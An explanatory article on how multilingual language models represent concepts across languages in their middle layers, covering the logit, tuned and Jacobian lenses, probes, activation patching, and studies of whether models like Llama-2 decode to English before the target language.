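# Concepts shared across languages in the middle layers of language models, and how perturbing them brings out translations

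## How a language model turns internal states into words, and how these states are read and changed

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes many languages with one set of weights. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text, and it learns to translate to some extent in the process, without a dictionary or a separate part for each language. Researchers have found signs that the middle layers represent a word's meaning in a form that several languages share, and that the model chooses a word in a particular language only in later layers. If so, disturbing the choice of word or language should sometimes produce a translation instead of gibberish.

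### From a prompt to the next word

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, a prompt that lists four French words with their Chinese translations. The prompt ends with a fifth French word, "fleur", followed by the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark. The correct continuation is 花, "flower".

Llama-2 is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 entries. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2. Then come the layers, 32 of them in that model. Each one computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

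$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \text{update}$$

The vector at one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*. Each layer updates the hidden state by adding the outputs of attention, which brings in information from hidden states at earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The hidden states at a position therefore form a running sum, called the *residual stream*. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position, which in this example is the opening quotation mark. That vector must contain all the information relevant to the prediction, including that the next word is Chinese and should mean "flower".

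The *middle layers* are those between the early layers, which process the input tokens, and the last few layers, which determine the next token. Where they begin and end differs by model.

To get from the final hidden state to a word, the model multiplies it by a matrix called the *unembedding*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, the *logit*. For a token $t$ with row $u_t$, the logit is $z_t = u_t \cdot h$, so it is high when the hidden state points in roughly the direction of that row. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

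$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

### One concept, several vocabulary entries

The vocabulary has no entry for the concept of a flower. It has entries for strings of characters. "Flower" has its own row in the unembedding and 花 has another, and "fleur" has a third, or at least the fragment it starts with does. Each is a *word form*, the word that expresses the concept in one language. As far as the unembedding is concerned they are three unrelated items competing for the same total of probability, and at some point the model has to favour one of them. Dividing one softmax probability by another shows what that comes down to:

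$$\frac{P(\text{花})}{P(\text{flower})} = e^{(u_{\text{花}} - u_{\text{flower}}) \cdot h}$$

A lead of two logits makes one word about seven times as likely as the other. If the two words name the same flower in different languages, a hidden state can raise both logits together, which makes words for flowers more likely than words for stones. It can also change the difference between the two logits, which determines the language. Only experiments can show whether a trained network does both at once or in separate steps.

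Many words are split into several tokens. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the French "nuage" (cloud), which starts with the token "nu"; the model produces the rest in later steps. The model has largely chosen the word by then, so researchers track a long word by the tokens that can begin it. For "flower", Wendler and colleagues add up the probabilities of "f", "fl", "flow", "flower" and the variants with a leading space. This sum overstates the probability of "flower", because "f" also begins many other words. The method also can't distinguish between translations that start with the same token, so they excluded pairs like "photograph" and "photographier". Dumas and colleagues count synonyms as well, so "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" are all accepted as French for "shop".

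Chinese gives the cleanest measurements. In Wendler and colleagues' word-repetition task, all 139 Chinese words were single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary, compared with 45 of 104 German words and 15 of 115 Russian words.

### Reading a hidden state

In normal use only the last hidden state meets the unembedding. But hidden states have the same size at every layer, so nothing stops a researcher from applying the unembedding early:

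$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\left(U \cdot \text{norm}(h^{(j)})\right)$$

Here $h^{(j)}$ is the hidden state after layer $j$, $U$ is the unembedding and "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies to its final state. The result is a probability for every token, as though the network had stopped at layer $j$. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced this method in *interpreting GPT* and named it the *logit lens*. On a 48-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and the middle layers usually gave fairly good ones. For instance, after "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor" and a later one was the correct "oregressive".

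The lens is not guaranteed to work. A network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would return garbage. According to nostalgebraist, transformers mostly avoid this because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use throughout. Even so, the lens misses some information. When a text repeated a phrase containing "plasma", GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the lens ranked the word low until the very last layers. The model must have carried the word in a form that the lens does not pick up.

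A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on hidden states with known labels, such as the language of the text, while the language model stays frozen. It usually multiplies the state by one learned matrix and applies a softmax. If it does well on new examples, the label is recoverable from the state.

A single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* addresses this problem. It is a separate network that rebuilds a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. The set typically contains 16 to 128 times as many directions as the hidden state has entries, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Training penalises both bad reconstructions and the use of too many directions at once. Each direction is called a *feature*, and a good one tends to stand for one thing,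 such as food. A transcoder is similar, but it is trained to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from the block's input.

### Changing a hidden state

*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another run. Given a source prompt $S$ and a target prompt $T$, the researcher overwrites the state at one position and layer,

$$h_i^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S),$$

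and lets the remaining layers finish. Suppose $S$ asks for a translation of "book" and $T$ for a translation of "lemon". If the patched run answers with a word for book, then the copied state carried that concept in a form the later layers can use.

*Ablation* removes a component, a feature or a direction from the computation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. If the output then gets worse, the model was relying on what was removed.

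*Steering* adds a multiple of a chosen direction $v$ to a hidden state $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. The direction may be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, or the difference between the average state on prompts that have some property and the average on prompts that lack it. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the property.

The logit lens and the linear probe read a hidden state without changing it. They show what information can be found there, but later layers may well never use some of it. Patching, ablation and steering change the state, so they can show what the output depends on. Features can be used in both ways, since a researcher can watch when one is active or switch it off. Zhang and colleagues accordingly class readings with the unembedding as correlational, and rate the causal strength of probing as weak and that of patching and ablation as strong. However, interventions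 can introduce artifacts. An edited state may be one that the model would never produce by itself, and a strange output may then reflect only the damage done by the edit. It therefore helps to use both kinds of method on the same prompts. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a study of how models translate, follows predictions through the layers with the logit lens and then uses patching to locate the states that cause them.

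### Shared structure in earlier models

Researchers had already used early forms of several of these methods on multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model that Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. It is an encoder, so it reads a whole passage at once and fills in missing words rather than writing text from left to right. Nothing in its input marked the language, and its training included no translation exercise. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), Pires, Schlinger and Garrette trained it further to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script. It then labelled Hindi, in Devanagari script, with 91% accuracy. This was an easy case because Urdu and Hindi are very similar apart from the script. When the model was trained on English and tested on Japanese, its accuracy was only 49%.

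In their other, more informative experiment, they averaged the hidden states of each sentence into one vector and computed the mean difference between the English and German versions of 5,000 sentences. They then added this same difference to each English vector. In all but the bottom layers, the German sentence nearest to the result was the correct translation more than half the time. So going from English to German was roughly the same shift for every sentence.

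Shared spelling does not explain why models represent concepts similarly across languages. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained eight-layer models on two languages at a time and varied what the languages shared. Removing all shared vocabulary lowered scores on a test of inference between sentences by about one point, while giving each language its own copy of the first six layers lowered them by more than 22.

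Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, found that multilingual BERT aligns languages in its lower half. They reset two layers at a time to random values and then trained the model to parse English. Resetting the first two layers lowered parsing scores by one point in English and by nearly 16 points on average in other languages, while resetting the last two did almost no harm. The similarity between the hidden states of sentences and their translations rose until about layer 5, then declined.

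The hidden states still contained information about the language of the text. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020) showed that a simple classifier could identify the language from averaged states as accurately as the best systems of the time. Subtracting each language's average from its states made them more language-neutral.

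The earlier work closest to the experiments on newer models is *It's not Greek to mBERT*, by Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). They supposed that a word's vector is the sum of a language part and a meaning part. To find the language part, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the language, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this 20 times. They then deleted language information from the model's last-layer states for English words and from its output vocabulary.

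The deletion reduced the English share of the model's ten best guesses for a word from 78% to 41%. For "mother", the Russian and Greek words for mother replaced guesses such as "father", "native" and "the". The new guesses were on average almost as close in meaning to the original word as the old ones, so the deletion did more than add noise. The top guess was still English 87% of the time, so translations more often ranked below the original word than replaced it.

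Gonen and colleagues also tried switching a word's language by subtracting the average English vector from the word's vector and adding the average vector of another language. This put the correct translation among the top ten predictions 46% of the time, compared with 24% for taking the nearest words. Prompting the model with a fill-in sentence reached 70%, so adding and subtracting vectors evidently missed much of the model's translation knowledge. These results all come from the output end of an encoder, so they do not establish where in the network the shared meaning is represented.

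### One representation, and whose

For models that write text, there are two things to find out. One is whether a single representation of a concept serves all languages. Dumas and colleagues illustrate the possibility with a hidden state that splits into two parts,

$$z = z_{\text{concept}} + z_{\text{language}},$$

which lie in perpendicular subspaces, so that either can change while the other stays put. The first part is then the *concept representation*, and it is language-independent if it works the same whatever the input or output language. The alternative is that concept and language are entangled. The model would then hold something like "flower-in-French", and would need a specific mapping from there to "flower-in-Chinese".

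A second question is whether any shared representation is neutral or in effect English. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese 0.13%, so a detour through English would not be surprising. On the "fleur" prompt, the logit lens shows "flower" in the middle layers before 花. The language that a probe assigns to a hidden state is called the state's *latent language*. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) argue in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* that this is an estimate, not an observation, because different probes can assign different languages to the same state. A shared representation also need not be neutral. The same vector could serve French and Chinese equally well and still lie closer to the unembedding row for "flower" than to the row for 花, because the model was trained on far more English.

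## Latent language: whose words the middle layers decode to

A model often answers a non-English question better if it first translates the question into English. Wendler and colleagues asked whether Llama-2 does something similar internally without being told to. Many researchers and journalists assumed it does, but Wendler and colleagues knew of no earlier test of this on hidden states.

### Three tasks with one right answer

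Many tokens that the logit lens shows belong to more than one language. "An", for instance, is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore needed prompts whose next word is obvious and specific to one language.

The "fleur" prompt comes from their translation task, in which the model translated French, German or Russian words into Chinese, so neither side contained English. In the repetition task, both sides of each line were Chinese, and the model only had to copy the last word. The cloze task was a little harder. GPT-4 wrote a sentence describing each word, and the researchers blanked out the word and translated the sentence. After two solved examples, the model might see a sentence about something that grows in gardens and is often given as a gift, and it should continue with the word for "flower".

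To find suitable words, they searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, whose English translation is also a single token. For such a pair the lens gives both probabilities directly. For longer words they used the sum over possible first tokens, which as a formula is

$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P(t \mid h^{(j)})$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the right answer in language $\ell$, and $\text{Start}(w_\ell)$ contains every vocabulary token that can begin it. For a Chinese character, this includes the token for the first byte of its encoding, because Llama-2 can also spell characters byte by byte. The English and Chinese values usually add up to less than one, because other tokens have the rest of the probability. When both are near zero, the measure gives no information about the language of the state. It also covers only the languages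 the researcher chose to look up.

### From "fleur" to 花

In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese answer has any noticeable probability. The lens's predictions there are nearly random, with an entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) of about 14 bits, equivalent to an even choice among some 16,000 tokens. Around the middle of the network, the English word's probability rises sharply and the entropy drops. The English word's probability then declines while the Chinese word's slowly grows, overtakes it and rises steeply in the last five layers. These are averages over 353 translation prompts. The "fleur" prompt follows the same course, decoding to no usable word at first, then to "flower", then to 花.

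The sequence was the same in all three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), and it also appeared in the cloze task. In the translation task, the source word had zero probability throughout. When the model translated "fleur" to 花, the word the lens showed before 花 appears nowhere in the prompt, so the lens wasn't picking up a word copied from the prompt.

Wendler and colleagues also mapped the hidden states from German-to-Chinese prompts, placing each state close to the tokens it makes likely. The English answers formed one cluster and the Chinese answers another, and across the layers the states passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. This suggests that a middle-layer state favours English words in general, as well as the correct word.

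Chinese repetition was an exception, because the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word or faster. Wendler and colleagues suspected tokenization was the reason, since Llama-2 splits many of the French words and most of the Russian ones into several tokens, and English came first in those languages. But their check on Estonian does not fit this explanation well. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian overtook English in the middle layers during repetition, much as Chinese did. Perhaps copying depends less on the word's meaning. English came first again when Llama-2 translated into Estonian. Mistral-7B, a model from another company, gave the same results as Llama-2 on the Chinese tasks.

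### How close the hidden states come to the words

Softmax exaggerates small differences, so the probabilities alone do not show how "English" a state is. Wendler and colleagues therefore also measured where the states lie, using the translation task and the largest Llama-2. After normalisation, a hidden state there has a length of about 90, and the token vectors (the rows of the unembedding) have an average length of 1.52. A logit is then roughly

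$$z_t \approx 90 \times 1.52 \times \cos(h, u_t) \approx 137 \cos(h, u_t).$$

If a state's cosine with "flower" is 0.03 higher than its cosine with 花, the logit for "flower" is about four higher, which makes "flower" about 60 times as likely. A state can therefore decode almost entirely to English even though it is only slightly closer to the English word than to the Chinese one.

The next thing they measured was how much of a hidden state affects the logits at all. They compared its cosines with all token vectors to the cosines of the token vectors with one another, and called the result *token energy*:

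$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t\, \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\, \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Up to about layer 70 of 80, $E$ stays near 20%. This means that a hidden state's typical cosine with a token vector is a fifth of the typical cosine between two token vectors, and most of the state lies in directions that hardly affect any logit. Later layers can still use what is in those directions, but the lens does not show it. In the last ten layers, $E$ rises to 30% as the prediction switches from English to Chinese.

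From these measurements they derived a three-phase account of the 80-layer model:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Token energy | Leading language | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none | input space |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English | concept space |
| 71–80 | low | rising to 30% | Chinese | output space |

In input space, the model joins fragments into words and words into larger units, but does not yet predict the next token. In concept space, the hidden state represents what the next word should mean. It lies near all the tokens that could express this meaning, but nearest to the English ones, because the training data contained much more English. The state also contains information about the context and the target language, so its token energy is still low. In output space, the model turns the concept into a word of the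 target language and drops information not needed for the next token.

Wendler and colleagues devised this account to fit the measurements and did not test it on new predictions. The low token energy shows that the middle-layer states contain a lot besides the next word, but not that the rest is a language-neutral concept. They acknowledged that they understood little of the structure of the concept space.

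### The case for "thinking in English"

Written out, the argument that Llama-2 thinks in English has three premises:

1. In the middle layers, the logit lens gives the English word a higher probability than the target word, even when the prompt contains no English.
2. The word that the lens ranks highest is the form in which the model represents the concept at that layer.
3. The later layers produce the target word from this English word.

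If all three hold, Llama-2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and "flower" into 花.

The first premise is well supported for Llama-2 and short tasks like these, but the second has much weaker support. The unembedding has no row for a bare concept, so the lens always outputs a word, whatever the state represents. If the state represented a shared concept slightly closer to "flower" than to 花, the reading would be the same as if the model had chosen the English word. The third premise holds only if the Chinese word depends on the English one, but the lens shows only that English comes before Chinese. Testing for that dependence requires changing the hidden states.

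Wendler and colleagues interpret the model's internal lingua franca as concepts that are biased towards English, which makes English a pivot only "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". They reject the idea that the model first translates into English and then works from the translation. Their reading is better supported, because it explains the lens results equally well and also fits the low token energy. It still allows for a real bias, since concepts that a model learned mostly from English text may follow English usage.

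In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defended the stronger view. They objected that the earlier evidence came from single words, so they had four newer models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared among the words the lens decoded. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as English words, while "du" and "le" did not.

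In Mandarin, the share of words with such an English precursor was 71% for Gemma-2-27B, 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 41% for Aya-23-35B. Aya-23 has the most multilingual training of the four and Gemma-2 the least. But the amount of multilingual training cannot be the only factor, because Mixtral and Llama-3.1 also differed in French and German, which are well represented in both models' training text. Words spelled the same as in English, like Dutch "water", somewhat inflate the figures for the European languages, but not for Mandarin.

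These results extend the first premise to ordinary sentences, but they also limit what "thinking in English" could mean. If a model composed an English sentence and then translated it, English articles and prepositions should appear too, but they seldom did in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23. English words appeared mostly for nouns and verbs, which carry the most meaning. One would also expect this pattern from a concept space close to English. Schut and colleagues based their stronger conclusion partly on steering experiments, which bear more directly on the third premise.

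### Other training data, other latent languages

If the middle layers decode mainly to English words because of the training text, a model trained on different text should decode to different words. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Only 0.1% of Llama-2's training text is Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

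They used 166 sets of matching words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so they chose words that the two languages write differently. The difference may only come in the second character, as with 原則 and 原则 ("principle"), and the first-token measure would then be useless. Instead they multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a word:

$$P(w) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

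To get $p_2$, they fed the model the correct first token and applied the lens again at the same layer. They repeated this token by token to the end of the word.

On Japanese prompts, the middle layers of Llama-2 decoded to English and those of Swallow to a mixture of English and Japanese. Those of LLM-jp decoded to almost no English on the Japanese repetition and cloze tasks. Neither Swallow nor LLM-jp was trained on much French or Chinese. LLM-jp's middle layers decoded to more Japanese than English before a Chinese answer, and the reverse before a French one. Swallow's decoded to both English and Japanese, usually with more English.

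Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended the comparison to eight models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. On cloze prompts in their special language, models that started out English-centric and were then trained further still decoded mostly to English, while models trained on a mixture from the start decoded mainly to their special language. The exception was Lucie, trained on about one third French and one third English, which sometimes favoured English words. Zhong and colleagues attributed this to words that exist in both languages. Swallow's later training was 90% Japanese, yet its middle layers kept more English than those of a model that had learned both languages together, so the final training mixture is not the only factor that affects which language the middle layers decode to.

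In their translation example, which resembles the "fleur" prompt, the models were asked for the Chinese translation of the French word "préparation", which is 准备. Llama-2's intermediate layers decoded to "prepar", the beginning of an English word, while those of the newer LLM-jp-3 decoded to 準備, the Japanese word. In models like LLM-jp-3, the lens often showed a language similar to the source first, then one similar to the target, and finally the target itself. Zhong and colleagues called this sequence a "probabilistic cascade".

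These findings make it hard to say that a model thinks in any one language. If Llama-2 thinks in English, then by the same reasoning LLM-jp would think in Japanese when it writes Chinese and in English when it writes French. The concept-space interpretation fits the findings better, because it only requires the middle-layer state to lie near the words that the model knows best. But it has to be extended, because if the nearest words change with the target language, the middle-layer states already contain some information about that language.

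In some cases the bias affected the answer as well as the language. When Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese when the school year starts in Japan, Llama-2's middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start. The correct "four", for April, became the favoured answer only in later layers. In the later study, Zhong and colleagues asked 49 questions about "our country" in each language. Llama-2 favoured American answers through most of its middle layers even on Japanese prompts, and the Japanese models did not. The question set is small, and Llama-2 may simply have learned more about America.

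Aya-23, which Cohere trained on a balanced mixture of 23 languages, falls between Llama-2 and LLM-jp. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared the 8-billion-parameter version with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B on 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, Japanese words appeared in layers 20 to 27. Llama-3.1 showed mostly English until the end, and Chinese-LLaMA-2 showed Chinese through most of its layers.

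Across all tasks, the probabilities in Aya-23 differed significantly from those in Llama-3.1 for eight of the 13 languages. The output language affected the readings more than the input language did. Being the output language made a significant difference for 12 languages, and being the input language made one for seven. But English still had the highest probability in Aya-23's middle layers. The English-to-Chinese example is also weaker evidence than "fleur", because the English word was in the prompt. Some of the apparent Japanese may be Chinese, because Trinley and colleagues could not remove every overlap between the two scripts.

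Bayazit and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by keeping English out of the prompts. They applied the first-token measure to three models of similar size but different accuracy on exam questions in 44 languages: Llama-2-7B (28%), Aya-23-8B (40%) and Apertus-8B (53%). On translation prompts, English competed strongly with the target language through much of Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, where the target word also rose in earlier layers. English was less prominent in other probes of the same models.

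### Models of 2025 and 2026

An English phase still occurs in some recent models. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) had models answer exam questions in five languages other than English and identified the language of every word that the lens decoded. In Qwen-3-32B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, English dominated until layer 55 of 64, and the language of the prompt became more common only after that. In Bloom, a 2022 model trained on 46 languages, English stayed below 10%, and the middle layers decoded to no clear language.

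The Qwen-3 result probably overstates how much the model detours through English. The model answered these exam questions in the language of the prompt only 45% of the time, so many of the English words in its middle layers may have belonged to English answers. The "fleur" prompt does not have this problem, because the model outputs the Chinese word.

Further training can delay the shift to English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens to compare models on difficult science questions, and found that Qwen-3 moved to English tokens in earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, they found that the models' internal predictions develop in much the same way in every language and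 broadly match the pattern in English.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to locate the phases in three models. They took sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the state at the last position from the good run into the bad one, a layer at a time:

| Model | Output turns English | Sentence content transfers | Closely related target languages separate |
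|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | layer 16 of 34 | layer 17 | layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | layer 18 of 32 | layer 19 | layer 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | layer 13 of 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

The order resembles the one in Llama-2, with English around the middle and the specific target language late. In Gemma-3 and Qwen3.5, the state that first turned the output into English did so about equally well whichever sentence it came from. At that layer, it apparently supplied a general push towards English, but not yet the English words for the sentence. Qian and Scherrer call this push an English default. That term may be too strong, because the good runs in this comparison were already translations into English. In Gemma-3, some other widely used languages in Latin script took over at about the same depth as English.

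Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, also point out that recent models do better in other languages than in English on some tasks. This would be surprising if every answer had to pass through English, but it could still happen if the concept space merely lies closer to English.

The Llama-2 result therefore holds for several newer models trained mostly on English. In models with a different training mixture, it is weaker or another language takes the place of English. Whether it holds for the strongest current models is unknown, because the lens requires a model's weights and the companies keep these secret. Even with the weights, the decoded language can depend on the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) used two lenses with an extra fitted step to decode the same hidden state of Qwen3.5-9B on a Chinese question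 about the capital of the UK. The lens fitted on English text gave "London", and the one fitted on Chinese text gave 伦敦.

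## What a probe's reading means: decodable, nearby or used

Two lenses gave "London" and 伦敦 for the same hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B, so a single lens reading cannot settle which language a model is working in. It isn't obvious either what "working in English" means for a list of numbers. The phrase can stand for three different claims:

- English words are *decodable* from the hidden state: some lens turns it into English words.
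- The state is *nearby*: it resembles the states that the model produces when it reads English text.
- The English content is *used*: the model's answer would change if someone removed or replaced it.

Closeness to a single English word is a form of decodability, because the word's logit depends on that closeness. Closeness to English text is a separate property, because the states a model produces while reading English also contain grammar, topic and much else that a lens may never show.

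### When the three claims come apart

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied the Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic. They read hidden states with the Jacobian lens, a new relative of the logit lens. In one experiment, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was Python. This made "python" much more prominent in the lens's readings but barely changed the reading of a linear probe for Python code, which responded strongly to real Python. Their method partly produced this contrast, because they had removed from the probe whatever the lens could pick up. It is harder to dismiss the opposite mismatch, in which a past-tense sentence moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations while the lens ranked the word "past" far down its list.

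A model can also use a property whose name is not decodable. When Claude predicted the next word of a passage in British spelling, it wrote "colour", yet the name of the dialect could be decoded at few or no positions in the passage.

The reverse happened with a Spanish passage. The word "Spanish" was about equally prominent in the readings whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "French", the model called the language French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word was decodable in both tasks, but the model used it only to name the language.

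These examples concern the names of languages and other properties, but claims about latent language are usually about the words of a language. A state that decodes to the word "Spanish" doesn't necessarily decode to Spanish words.

### Three probes for the same hidden states

Bayazit and colleagues tested whether different probes find the same latent language. They used up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to Apertus-8B, and up to 27 languages. Each probe turns a hidden state into a probability $q(\ell)$ for every candidate language $\ell$.

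The logit lens needs no fitting, but it assumes that all layers use the final layer's coordinates. This assumption often fails in early layers, and the lens then outputs fragments. Even where it roughly holds, softmax exaggerates the difference when the English entry has a slightly higher score. Bayazit and colleagues link the English readings to the unembedding, which keeps an English bias even where a different kind of probe gives English much less probability.

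Nora Belrose and colleagues devised the *tuned lens* to correct for the change of coordinates between layers. For each layer $j$ it adds a fitted matrix $A_j$ and a fitted vector $b_j$:

$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\left(U \cdot \text{norm}(A_j h^{(j)} + b_j)\right)$$

Training adjusts both until the result predicts the model's final state as well as possible. This can hide an intermediate language. Suppose a middle-layer state contains the concept of a flower and, separately, a signal that the next word should be Chinese. The model may not combine the two until later layers, but the fitted matrix can combine them immediately by raising the score of 花 for each, since that brings the prediction closer to the final answer. The lens then shows 花 at a layer where the model has not yet settled on it. Wendler and colleagues had already raised this concern.

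Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar in Claude. On a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the logit lens showed "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer. The tuned lens showed mainly the answer, with "big" only at lower ranks in some layers. In the early layers, the tuned lens's fitted matrix had almost no effect, and the lens's better predictions there came from the vector $b_j$, which is the same for every input.

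A *Gaussian mixture* does not decode the state at all. Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language at each layer. They described each language's states as a cloud with a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$. A new state gets a high probability for a language if it lies well inside that language's cloud:

$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_m \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)}$$

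Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a normal distribution, and the sum runs over all candidate languages. This probe is biased towards the language of the input, because its training states are labelled by input language. It can also miss a resemblance to another language that all texts in the input language share. If all French texts passed through states close to English words, the probe would still assign those states to French, because they were labelled French in training.

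### Measuring the disagreement

For translation and similar tasks, researchers could use the lenses to look up the known answer in each language. Ordinary text has no such answer, so Bayazit and colleagues generated short continuations from hidden states around the middle of each text and classified them with a language-identification program. The mixture classified the hidden states directly.

They compared the resulting distributions with four measures:

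- Entropy here measures the spread over languages instead of tokens.
- Dominance is the probability of the top language.
- The pivot rate is the share of prompts where the top language is not the language of the task.
- Agreement is how often two probes have the same top language.

If a probe gives 60% English, 30% French and 10% Turkish on a French prompt, the dominance is 0.6, the entropy is about 1.3 bits, and the prompt counts as a pivot to English.

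On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave far more English than the mixture did. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Between half and three quarters of the way through the network, the logit lens still showed a lot of English, while the mixture already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens also shifted probability towards that language. In Apertus-8B, one of the most multilingual models in the comparison, both the logit lens and the mixture gave little English in late layers. Even there, the mixture could give a third language more probability than the language of the question.

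The probes must disagree because they rely on different kinds of evidence in the state. Each question was in a single language and called for an answer in that language, so one probe couldn't have been detecting the source language of a translation while the other detected the target language.

The mixture also showed languages mixing earlier. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, its dominance dropped sharply near the start of the network and recovered from the middle layers on. In Apertus, it stayed low until the late layers. In OLMo-2, whose training centred on English, the languages stayed apart through nearly all layers. Decoded languages generally changed much later.

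However, some of the English does not come from the unembedding. The mixture showed a marked but temporary rise in pivots to English in Aya-23, and pivots to both English and other languages in Llama-2. In Apertus, nearly all its pivots were to languages other than English.

The subject of the questions had little effect on these patterns. Using 21 candidate languages instead of nine lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, as one would expect with more options. Training a model to follow instructions made little difference, although Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to shift the model towards English because such training data are often less multilingual.

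They also probed ten saved copies each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo-2, the mixture separated the languages from the first copy on, while the dominance of the decoded language settled after the first 20 to 30% of training. Confident pivots, in which another language had a probability of at least 0.6, stayed rare in the mixture but slowly became more common in the decoded text. In Apertus, the readings of both probes changed abruptly between about 20% and 40% of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9.

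Agreement between the two probes stayed low throughout, especially in Apertus. If both were noisy readings of one internal language, they should have agreed more as each became more confident, but they did not.

The comparison cannot show which probe is right, because nobody has an independent record of a model's internal language. Bayazit and colleagues ran no experiments that changed hidden states, and they left out languages with very little text. Most of their models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the disagreement may look different in larger ones. How the probes are fitted can also shift the absolute values, although Bayazit and colleagues expect the trends to hold.

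### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it isn't about to do so. The lens uses a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, that describes how a small change to an earlier hidden state would change the model's final states. The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final state per unit of change in the $k$-th number of the earlier one.

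On a single prompt, this matrix mixes what a concept generally disposes the model to say with what the model does with it in that context. Averaging over many prompts keeps the general part:

$$J_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(j)}_{t}}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, $t$ is the position of the nudged state, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, although ten texts were enough to beat the older lenses. The lens itself is the logit lens with this matrix inserted:

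$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\left(U \cdot \text{norm}(J_j h^{(j)})\right)$$

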